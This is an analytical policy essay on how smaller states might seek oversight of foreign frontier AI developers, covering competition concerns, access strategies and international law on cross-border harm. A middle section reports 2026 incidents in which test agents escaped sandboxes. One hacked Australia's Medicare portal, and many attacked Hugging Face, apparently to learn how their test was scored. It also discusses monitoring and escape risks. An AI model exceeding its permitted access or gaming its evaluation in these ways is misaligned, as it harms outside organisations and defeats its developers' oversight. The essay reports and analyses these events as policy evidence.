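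The objection also partly applies to written reports. A rival who learns that a new training method works knows which research to pursue without stealing anything, and anyone in Beijing can read what an American company publishes. Developers can therefore keep such methods out of their published reports, as they would an unpatched software flaw, and foreign governments may have to let a few trusted people see the details instead. The risk of theft is a strong argument against frequent inspections by many states, but it hardly justifies disclosing nothing about an incident.

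### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks that safety rules would mainly benefit the companies calling for them. His essay for Cohere, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, appeared on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. In it, Gomez accuses a few Silicon Valley companies of seeking an exemption from competition law so that they can set the standards and the pace for everyone else, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

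Gomez's best example is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds, but it never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three approved firms. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds, and these firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez fears that approved AI evaluators would follow the same pattern, with the largest developers paying for the checks and newcomers unable to get approval.

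Il Foglio makes a similar criticism, describing a strategy of raising rivals' costs in which a company voluntarily adopts an expensive safeguard, then asks the state to impose it on competitors who can less easily afford it. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would bankrupt most start-ups. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, describes the timing of the calls for a slower pace as "very suspicious", because they came when cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones.

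Loke also believes that the companies' fears are genuine, and people can have a selfish reason for saying something true. The charge of self-interest is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and who pays the inspectors. If anything, it strengthens the case for foreign oversight, because the leading laboratories would find it harder to choose who oversees them if officials in Oslo and Nairobi also had a say.

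Governments can have selfish reasons too. France might be quicker to find faults in an American model if Mistral stood to gain its customers. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI that customers can run under their own control, and Gomez's warning against dependence on Silicon Valley helps promote that product. The company has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion. After Washington's restrictions on Anthropic in June, Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" (new enquiries from companies and governments), according to Observer.

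On 9 November, less than two months after Gomez's essay, Cohere signed the Paris declaration alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. In it, developers of frontier models promise to disclose capabilities and known risks and, where appropriate, to support evaluation by qualified independent experts. Gomez had not changed his position. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that in September he called the risks real and wanted a globally coordinated response, with solutions from the public and government in consultation with industry. The declaration gives oversight to national authorities and contains no exemption from competition law. But it also invites developers to help draft a common framework for evaluation, so a less charitable explanation is that Cohere disliked a club of large American companies and was happy to join a broader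 one. Signing also required little of Cohere. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

Gomez had praised Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord that left the companies to regulate themselves. Someone who shares Gomez's worry about the leading laboratories should be uneasy about this, since the companies choose their own auditors and meet to agree on the standards.

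Even a duty to disclose would burden small companies. A large company can hire staff to write the reports, while a start-up might have to take engineers off other work. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems from his proposed tests, and foreign governments could do the same in their own requests. They would lose little, because a company that cannot afford to write a report is unlikely to have the money to train a frontier model.

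## The case for seeking access and protection instead of oversight

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers have a fair complaint about foreign AI developers but would be unwise to use their influence to pursue it. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he argues that the countries that will never have frontier AI are the ones that should worry. He told Tom Reed (2026) in an interview that by default they "capture all the risk" and few of the benefits. But he doubts that they can reduce the risk by trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop their models.

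### Leicht's argument

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* came out in January 2026. He wrote it for AI safety advocates, meaning the campaigners, researchers and funders who worry about catastrophic risk. Applied to governments, the argument is roughly this:

1. Outside pressure has done little to change how American companies develop AI, and it will do even less in future.
2. Applying that pressure uses up bargaining power and goodwill that a middle power needs for other purposes.
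3. A middle power can reduce some of the risks from AI at home.
4. It should therefore put its effort into doing that.

His main evidence for the first premise is the EU AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice carries out the Act very effectively. But he expects that if a rule became a real burden, the developer would call on Washington to help it escape the rule. He also doubts that the Act adds enough transparency beyond SB-53, California's law on frontier models, to justify the effort.

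Leicht thinks diplomacy has done worse. He suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the recent call at the UN for "red lines" on AI, which campaigners regard as an achievement. He gives two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, more credit for admitting in a paper what it would take for middle powers to stop the development of superintelligence. In his description, middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. The paper actually proposes starting with trade restrictions and keeping force for extreme cases. Leicht's objection applies to the milder steps too, since any member of the coalition could gain by leaving.

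Leicht expects outside pressure to become even less effective. The rules in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread abroad partly because mid-level officials worked out the details before politicians took much notice. AI now has every government's attention, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American technology companies. Leicht thinks even a Democratic administration would not invite Europeans to keep regulating those companies.

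This evidence is uneven. Repeated delays show that the EU is slow to enforce its law, but they don't show that the law would fail if enforced. The remark about the red lines is only an impression. Leicht also discusses attempts to constrain how companies develop AI, which go much further than asking for an incident report.

In support of the second premise, the essay lists three drawbacks: lost bargaining power, lost credibility and the risk of American retaliation. Much of the lost credibility is that of the safety movement, which American critics accuse of importing European ideas. That loss should matter more to a campaign group than to a government such as Norway's.

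The essay does not claim that states would lose access to models, but Leicht's later work makes that claim easy to add. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), he notes that the Trump administration bargains across unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. He is sure that an American government would eventually use its control over frontier models in the same way. A month later, Washington barred foreign access to two Anthropic models. The order showed that access can end overnight, but not that asking for oversight puts access at risk. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the order to a possible way around one model's safeguards.

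### What these states could seek instead

Access already depends on who the customer is. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for public release. It gave the model first to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Leicht expects this to become normal. American security agencies would get a new model first, followed by trusted defenders and then by companies that pass security checks. Everyone else would wait a few months, and might not get unrestricted use until the next model was going through the same stages. A shortage of chips limits access further, because each extra customer uses computing power that the developer could sell to someone else.

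Leicht proposes that allies secure a place in the queue by trading computing power for access. A country would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres on its soil, and the companies would guarantee it access to their best models. If a company broke this promise, the country could cut off the electricity, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If Washington tried to force a company to break the promise, the industry would have a reason to lobby against the order.

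Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with neighbours, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States by joining the Stargate data-centre project, while Japan hedges. Chatham House advises aligned countries to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and hedging countries to arrange replacement suppliers in advance.

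Leicht also wants governments to invest in defence. He thinks Europe cannot regulate American models, so if it took criminal misuse seriously, it would have to pay for protection instead. That could mean stronger network security, or checks on orders for biological materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

The most expensive option is for allied democracies to build a frontier model of their own. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. He calls having their own model the only sure protection against being cut off, but he does not expect them to build one. The project would need around three million advanced American chips, and the US government could refuse to let Nvidia sell them.

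Poorer countries can do much less of this. FAI's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a think-tank paper that recommends a similar strategy, is about nations with functioning economies and bureaucracies.

### What each measure does about loss of control

Most of these proposals respond to the risk of being cut off or left behind. The table compares their effects with those of two kinds of oversight.

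| Measure | Exposure to loss of control | Economic dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | Helps defenders find flaws before an attack, but gives no view of unreleased models | Reduces it while the guarantee holds |
| Back-up suppliers | Little effect | Reduces it |
| A key place in the supply chain | No direct effect, but adds weight to other demands | Reduces it |
| Domestic technical capacity | Helps the state recognise an attack and act on a warning | Makes it easier to change suppliers |
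| Network security and manual backups | Limits damage at home, but offers little protection in a global catastrophe | Little effect |
| Incident reports from abroad | Give warning while there is still time to limit the damage | No effect |
| Verification of safety claims | Could prevent a failure, if someone acts on the findings | No effect |

Access has an economic purpose, but it also improves safety. A hospital can use a strong model to find and close holes in its own network, which helps against both criminals and escaped AI agents. But the hospital learns nothing from today's model about its successor, which the developer may already be using internally. Leicht himself told Reed that the American laboratories use their best coding models in-house, which would leave any foreign competitor further behind. Foreign defenders would also fall further behind.

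Trading computing power for access might even add to the danger. Cheap energy helps developers build and run more powerful models, so if a dozen countries compete to offer it, they may speed up the projects that worry them. Leicht dismisses this concern because he thinks a larger supply of chips would spread the benefits of AI more fairly. He may be right about fairness, but his argument doesn't address the problem of control.

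Local defence can contain an intrusion, but it would not protect Norway from an AI system that had escaped for good and could overpower every government. Biological screening offers partial protection. It makes an engineered pandemic harder to start, whoever is behind it, but only where suppliers screen their orders.

Leicht could accept this and still reply that oversight would not save Norway either, because Washington would never agree to it. If so, Norway would do better to build a modest defence that works than to wait for a complete one. This is a good reason for a small country not to rely on a treaty for its security, and to pay for defence whatever happens in the negotiations. It is a weaker reason to ask for nothing, because some requests take little effort. A government already negotiating for access could ask for a clause requiring the company to report serious incidents. Chatham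 House recommends that access agreements set out both sides' obligations, and such a clause would fit easily among them.

Leicht's appeal to the national interest could also leave every country worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose 20 countries could jointly win better oversight that would spare each of them 3 units of expected loss, but each would lose goodwill in Washington worth 1 unit by taking part. If each country adds equally to the chance of success, a country that joins gains only 0.15 units (3 ÷ 20), while the other 19 gain 2.85 in total. A country that thinks only of itself should therefore stay out, yet if all 20 join, each ends up 2 units better off. Leicht is probably right that a coalition built on threats of sabotage would fall apart for this reason. But if the countries asked only for incident reports, and each lost less than 0.15 units by asking, even a selfish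 government would gain by joining.

### Whether the events of autumn 2026 weaken the argument

Eight months after Leicht's essay, 22 leaders endorsed Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they included the leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia, but not those of the United States or China. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration.

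Leicht wrote that nobody had got very far in persuading smaller governments that reducing existential risk was their main national priority. Signing a non-binding statement does not prove that they now see it that way. But his description of middle-power governments as too stretched to spare anything for global missions now looks too pessimistic, at least when the mission requires little of them.

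Leicht's claim that outside pressure doesn't change American development has held up better. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that he and Finland's president acted in response to concerns raised by people from the AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown nine days before the two leaders published their appeal. So the companies seem to have influenced the governments at least as much as the reverse. In the Paris declaration, the companies also promised early warnings, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this, and that Google and Meta did not sign. A clear counterexample to Leicht's view would be a developer that delayed or changed a model because a foreign government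 asked it to, against Washington's wishes. Neither document provides one.

The signatures weaken the second premise a little. Two of the leading American developers made promises to foreign governments even though the US government did not sign, so a country could request information without necessarily losing the companies' goodwill. The US government's reaction is harder to predict, and a voluntary declaration is a poor guide to how it would respond to a binding demand.

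### Demanding a slowdown

A post from the research group Forethought agrees with Leicht that middle powers should seek access first, but argues that they should be ready to use threats. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and warns that the United States could then dominate everyone else. To prevent this, it argues, middle powers should use the leverage they have because Washington needs their help against China. If the United States denies them frontier AI, they should be willing to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Leicht agrees that these countries have real leverage, but thinks that using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal.

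If the United States nevertheless came close to total dominance, the post says, middle powers should demand a pause or a slowdown, and that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush other countries. The post expresses serious doubts about both demands. Washington may refuse to pause, especially if it thinks the risk of misalignment is low, and a pause would only postpone the problem. A binding refusal would require Americans to give an AI system lasting military and political power, which they might well regard as insane, and other countries would find the refusal very hard to verify.

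The plan is also a weak response to loss of control, because it uses American dominance as the signal to demand a slowdown, and a misaligned model could escape long before the United States dominated anyone. A superintelligence designed to respect Norway's sovereignty would protect Norway only if its developers could make it behave as designed, and a misaligned one might not. The slowdown could reduce the risks of both American dominance and loss of control, provided that China slowed down too. The post also suggests giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if Washington breaks its promises. Destroying them might stop a rogue system that had not yet copied itself elsewhere, but it could also start a war.

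The post and Leicht's essay differ most over timing. Leicht argues that middle powers should first become strong by pursuing their own interests, which might then give them what he calls a "door back" to influencing AI development. The post warns that their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows, so they should start pressing now, for example by demanding to see the rules that govern how the US government's most powerful models behave. The post is more convincing on this point, partly because Leicht himself told Reed that a lead of a few months could compound as AI speeds up innovation. If he is right, a country that waits until it is strong may fall further behind.

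## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about risk across borders

In June 2026 an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test broke into an Australian government website. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*. The argument for giving exposed states information assumes that AI systems built in one country endanger people in others, and the Australian case is the best evidence so far that they do.

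### The break-in at Medicare

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the model behind it was unreleased. After failing to get non-public data from a federal health institute, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. It got in and opened non-public files on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia).

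Most of the dates in the table come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these messages in order.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
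| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
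| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 109 |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations | 144 |

Australia waited 83 days for notice of the break-in. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, which points to poor supervision. It found the incident only when it reviewed old test runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It then chose to wait at least 29 days before telling the Australians. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

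The portal stayed open while OpenAI checked, though some checking is reasonable because a false alarm wastes other people's time. Services Australia took five days after the email to confirm the flaw and take the site offline. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same speed, the portal would have closed around 17 August instead of 15 September. In the meantime, someone with worse intentions might have found the same flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

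The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. A warning does little good unless it reaches people who know whom else to tell, so a government that demands faster notice should also name an office to receive it.

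The damage was slight. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency's staff checked their own server logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described, but only OpenAI had records of the test itself and of any other sites the agent had visited.

Australia did not notice the intrusion by itself, which is more troubling for other countries. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Australia has a well-equipped signals intelligence agency, and a poorer country would be even less likely to spot an intruder that took little and left.

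### What Australia asked for and obtained

Albanese complained directly to Altman. His government set up a taskforce and wanted to know what the agent had done, which other systems it had accessed and why the warning came so late. OpenAI provided technical help and briefings, and published an apology on 29 September. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon, who said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should warn people even when its information is incomplete.

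Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if one interacts with the internet in a way it is not meant to. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the monitoring allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing. This suggests that the earlier delay of 83 days was technically avoidable. But another hack still happened, which suggests that OpenAI had become better at noticing break-ins than at preventing them.

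The government's rapid review made its recommendations on 10 November. Ministers accepted all 18, though some commit the government to very little. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is that departments look at options for criminal law reform, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

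Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could fine companies, with legislation to follow in 2027. The government is considering six duties for developers:

- to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- to identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- to notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- to allow independent evaluation of their models;
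- to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- to respond as standards and rules change.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The duty to maintain security at every stage is the most relevant to this incident, because the Medicare agent was part of an internal test and not a product on sale in Australia. It is unclear whether an Australian law could apply to such a test. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed rules.

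ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing laws. Head Topics reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, although the prime minister had announced the break-in to the world's press. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty. Australia has obtained only what OpenAI gave voluntarily: an apology, some technical information and a promise of quicker warnings. Its stronger demands depend on a law that the government has not yet put to parliament.

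Australia has also withheld some of the evidence. The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The tabled messages show that in September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly without mutual agreement. Officials had a fair reason for discretion while they were still fixing the portal. But a New Zealand official wondering whether similar agents had visited New Zealand government websites would have learned nothing from the Australian government's public statements until 24 September. Other exposed countries might often hear late if a reporting scheme relied on victims to warn them.

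### Two different kinds of attack in Canada

The evidence of misaligned agents in Canada is weaker. Transluce, an AI research firm, reported that agents had tried to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The Portuguese national web archive had captured 899 requests to the library's search service, including a series of hacking attempts that apparently failed. Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute them to the company. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

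An unidentified developer's agents seem to have tried to hack the Canadian government and failed, so it is wrong to say that an OpenAI agent hacked it. Transluce informed Ottawa only on 28 September, according to Global News' *An AI agent tried to hack Canadian government website, researchers say* (2026). That was 111 days after the later attempt, and the warning came from private researchers, not from a developer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

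Ottawa's first response was cautious. When asked about the Australian case, the industry department told Global News it was following developments closely and pointed to a public consultation on AI transparency that had closed on 23 September. *Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say* (Global News, 2026) reports that the consultation covered the oversight of AI agents and incidents.

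A more serious attack followed in November. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry discovered a breach in its online system for export permits, and that the government blamed malicious actors using AI tools. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. Britain's welfare department and the European Commission also suffered AI-assisted attacks that autumn. These attacks were deliberate misuse, so they don't show whether developers can control their models.

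They did, however, prompt Canada to act. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the world urgently needed a global technology stability board. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon would not say whether other countries had agreed to it. He also gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute $2 million for research on cyber defence.

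In 2026, criminals or spies using AI tools did far more known harm to Canada than misaligned agents did, so a minister with a limited budget could reasonably deal with the criminals and spies first. But the board would need information from developers to say anything useful about misalignment, and it could not make a company provide that information if it only had the power to make recommendations.

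### Break-ins disclosed by other developers

The July attack on Hugging Face was larger than the Australian break-in and also involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment to get information they needed for a task. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The attack did not clearly cross a border. The Straits Times describes Hugging Face as an American firm, though developers in many countries use its platform.

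Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet during testing and hack another company. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life.

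Press accounts of the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases do not identify the victims' countries, and the accounts of the Meta and Google cases do not establish whether the models had been released. These cases support the claim that several leading developers have accidentally let models attack outsiders, but they do not yet add to the evidence of harm abroad.

The full number of incidents is probably higher. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, and it is still searching about 50 petabytes of test records, dating back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar break-ins at Australian government websites. That is reassuring if the review was thorough, but Australia has to rely on the company's own account.

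All four developers are American. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer accidents, or they may only have disclosed fewer. An exposed government that judged the two countries by their published incidents would penalise the one whose companies had disclosed them.

### How much the incidents say about catastrophe

The Australian break-in shows that a model can act without authorization in a country where its developer has not released it, and that the people affected may not learn of it for months. This supports asking for incident reports but not demanding that AI development stop, because a leak of health statistics is far less serious than a disaster that kills people.

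On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the Medicare break-in was only a deviation. None of the published accounts describes an agent that carried on after its developer tried to stop it. In the Australian case, nobody at OpenAI tried because nobody there knew about the break-in. The company could presumably have switched the agent off at any moment, which is reassuring, but its failure to notice what the agent was doing is worrying.

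One mundane explanation for many of these cases is that the companies set up their tests badly. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Global News that a test environment with an internet connection was never a sandbox (a sealed space for testing software). If he is right, better engineering would prevent many such accidents. Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system that the government already wanted to replace. But this explanation offers other countries little reassurance, because they cannot inspect the sandbox and a more capable model could do much more harm through the same gap.

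How much the incidents should raise an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how likely they would be if the danger were small. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that frontier AI is heading for a catastrophic loss of control. She thinks incidents like these are 90 per cent likely if it is, and 60 per cent likely if it is not, because careless testing could cause them anyway. After seeing them, she should raise her estimate from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent (0.045 ÷ 0.615). If she had put the second likelihood at 10 per cent instead of 60, she should raise her estimate to about 32 per cent (0.045 ÷ 0.14).

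The smaller increase seems more accurate, given how many of the break-ins began in faulty test environments. But the incidents are still some evidence of risk. In several of them, a model pursued something without its developers' authorisation because that helped with its task. People who fear loss of control had predicted this behaviour, and they expect it to become dangerous as models grow more capable.

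The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is, with some considering it implausible and others likely. The report came out in February, before the companies disclosed any of these break-ins. According to the report, current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level that loss of control would require. It also says that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

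The report's judgement about current systems applies to the models of early 2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Unlike the Medicare case, an incident that ought to change a sceptic's mind might involve an agent hiding its actions from its developer, copying itself to machines elsewhere, or continuing to work after someone had ordered it to stop.

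## Whether the law on cross-border harm covers frontier AI

The best legal argument for a state worried about another country's AI rests on the no-harm rule. The rule is part of customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. Courts have applied it to fumes, river pollution and the climate, but not yet to an AI system.

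### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Transboundary harm*. Maljean-Dubois, a French legal scholar, traces the no-harm rule to this case and considers the rule firmly established in customary law.

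In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and warned nobody, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This is the closest precedent for a duty to report AI incidents, but it applies only when the state knows of the danger. The US government could not have warned Australia about the Medicare break-in until somebody had told US officials about it.

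In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held in 2010 that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. It also found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the mills without properly informing Argentina first, but Argentina received little more than a declaration of the breach. Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, and the Court let the one completed mill keep running.

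In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the ICJ confirmed that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate and that they owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The opinion is not binding, as JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) points out, but the customary duties it describes are. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* notes that these duties will bind the United States even after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

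### Why a government answers for private companies

OpenAI is not part of the US government, so the United States would not normally be responsible for what an OpenAI agent does. But it can be responsible for failing to supervise OpenAI. The ICJ's climate opinion confirms that a state may breach its duties by regulating private actors inadequately, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025).

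During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to attack Union merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in domestic matters. The arbitrators preferred the American demand for "active vigilance" and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. Having won that case, the United States would be poorly placed to argue that it cannot supervise AI companies because Congress has not passed the necessary law. After a fire at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence.

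Both examples come from the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. According to the Commission, the standard of due diligence rises with the danger and the state's resources, and changes with technology. A government must create a suitable system of regulation for hazardous businesses and apply it, but does not have to run them itself. By this standard, the United States probably owes more care over frontier AI than any other country.

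### What the 2001 articles require

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, as the Commission's former rapporteur Pemmaraju recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). A state can rely on an article only if it reflects customary international law, and the evidence for this comes almost entirely from environmental disputes. In 2015, the ICJ held in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that a state must notify and consult its neighbours if an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm to them. Other parts of the articles go further than any court has gone so far.

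| What the state of origin must do | Status in custom | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm (Article 3) | Firmly established | Light federal rules and some state laws |
| Require permission for the activity (Article 6) | Doubtful as a separate duty | No federal power to license models |
| Assess the risk to other states (Article 7) | Established for environmental harm | Voluntary testing |
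| Notify those states and wait up to six months for a reply (Article 8) | Notice established once an assessment finds a risk; the six-month wait is not | No duty to tell foreign governments |
| Consult them in good faith (Article 9) | Established once an assessment finds a risk | No regular procedure |
| Answer a worried state's documented request (Article 11) | Doubtful | No regular procedure |

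None of these duties gives other states a veto. If consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

### Applying the articles to a training run

Suppose an American company plans to train a model in Texas and then test whether its agents can hack. The United States is clearly the state of origin, because the activity takes place on its territory. If the company trained the model in the United Arab Emirates instead, the Emirates would have the main duty to prevent harm, since the Commission gives priority to the state with territorial jurisdiction. Countries that offer cheap energy for data centres in return for access to models could therefore take on this duty.

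The next step is to decide whether the run is risky enough. The Commission's definition covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" harm is more than detectable and has a real, measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. The leak of Medicare statistics would probably not qualify, but a small chance of an engineered pandemic would. The idea is still current. In August 2025 the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, used almost the same definition for environmental risks outside any state's jurisdiction.

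If the run qualifies, it would need Washington's authorisation, based on an assessment that includes harm abroad. The company could do the assessment, but an official or other designated body would have to evaluate it. Washington would then send Norway and other exposed states a warning with the relevant technical information, and wait up to six months for their replies. The wait is open to the earlier objection about a rival that escapes oversight, but it is one of the requirements least likely to be customary law.

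Under Article 14, the United States could withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, which would cover the model's weights and probably its training methods. But the Commission calls the exception narrow, and the United States would still have to share as much as it could, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of possible harm.

If Washington sent no notice, Norway could use Article 11 by writing to the State Department with reasonable grounds for believing that the run might cause Norway significant harm. The United States would then have to notify Norway or explain in writing why it need not. If Norway was not satisfied with the explanation, the two governments would have to consult promptly. During the talks, Norway could also ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary suspension. The Commission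 requires more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", but Norway could cite the break-ins of 2026. Norway would lose little by sending the letter, even if Article 11 is not custom.

### Where the argument is contested

The biggest difficulty is that the 2001 articles cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission explains that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. A weapons depot qualifies because its contents might explode, but the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war does not count. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the rules on cross-border harm to data centres' carbon emissions and water use, which easily meet the physical requirement. A model's behaviour is much harder to bring under the articles.

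The International Law Commission limited its rules on cross-border harm to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. It did this to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, which have little in common with a rogue agent. An American lawyer would say that a model is software, which does not itself cause physical harm. Norway could answer that an agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators has physical consequences, and that the tendency to cause them came from the training. That answer is plausible for an attack on a dam or a hospital but weak for stolen data.

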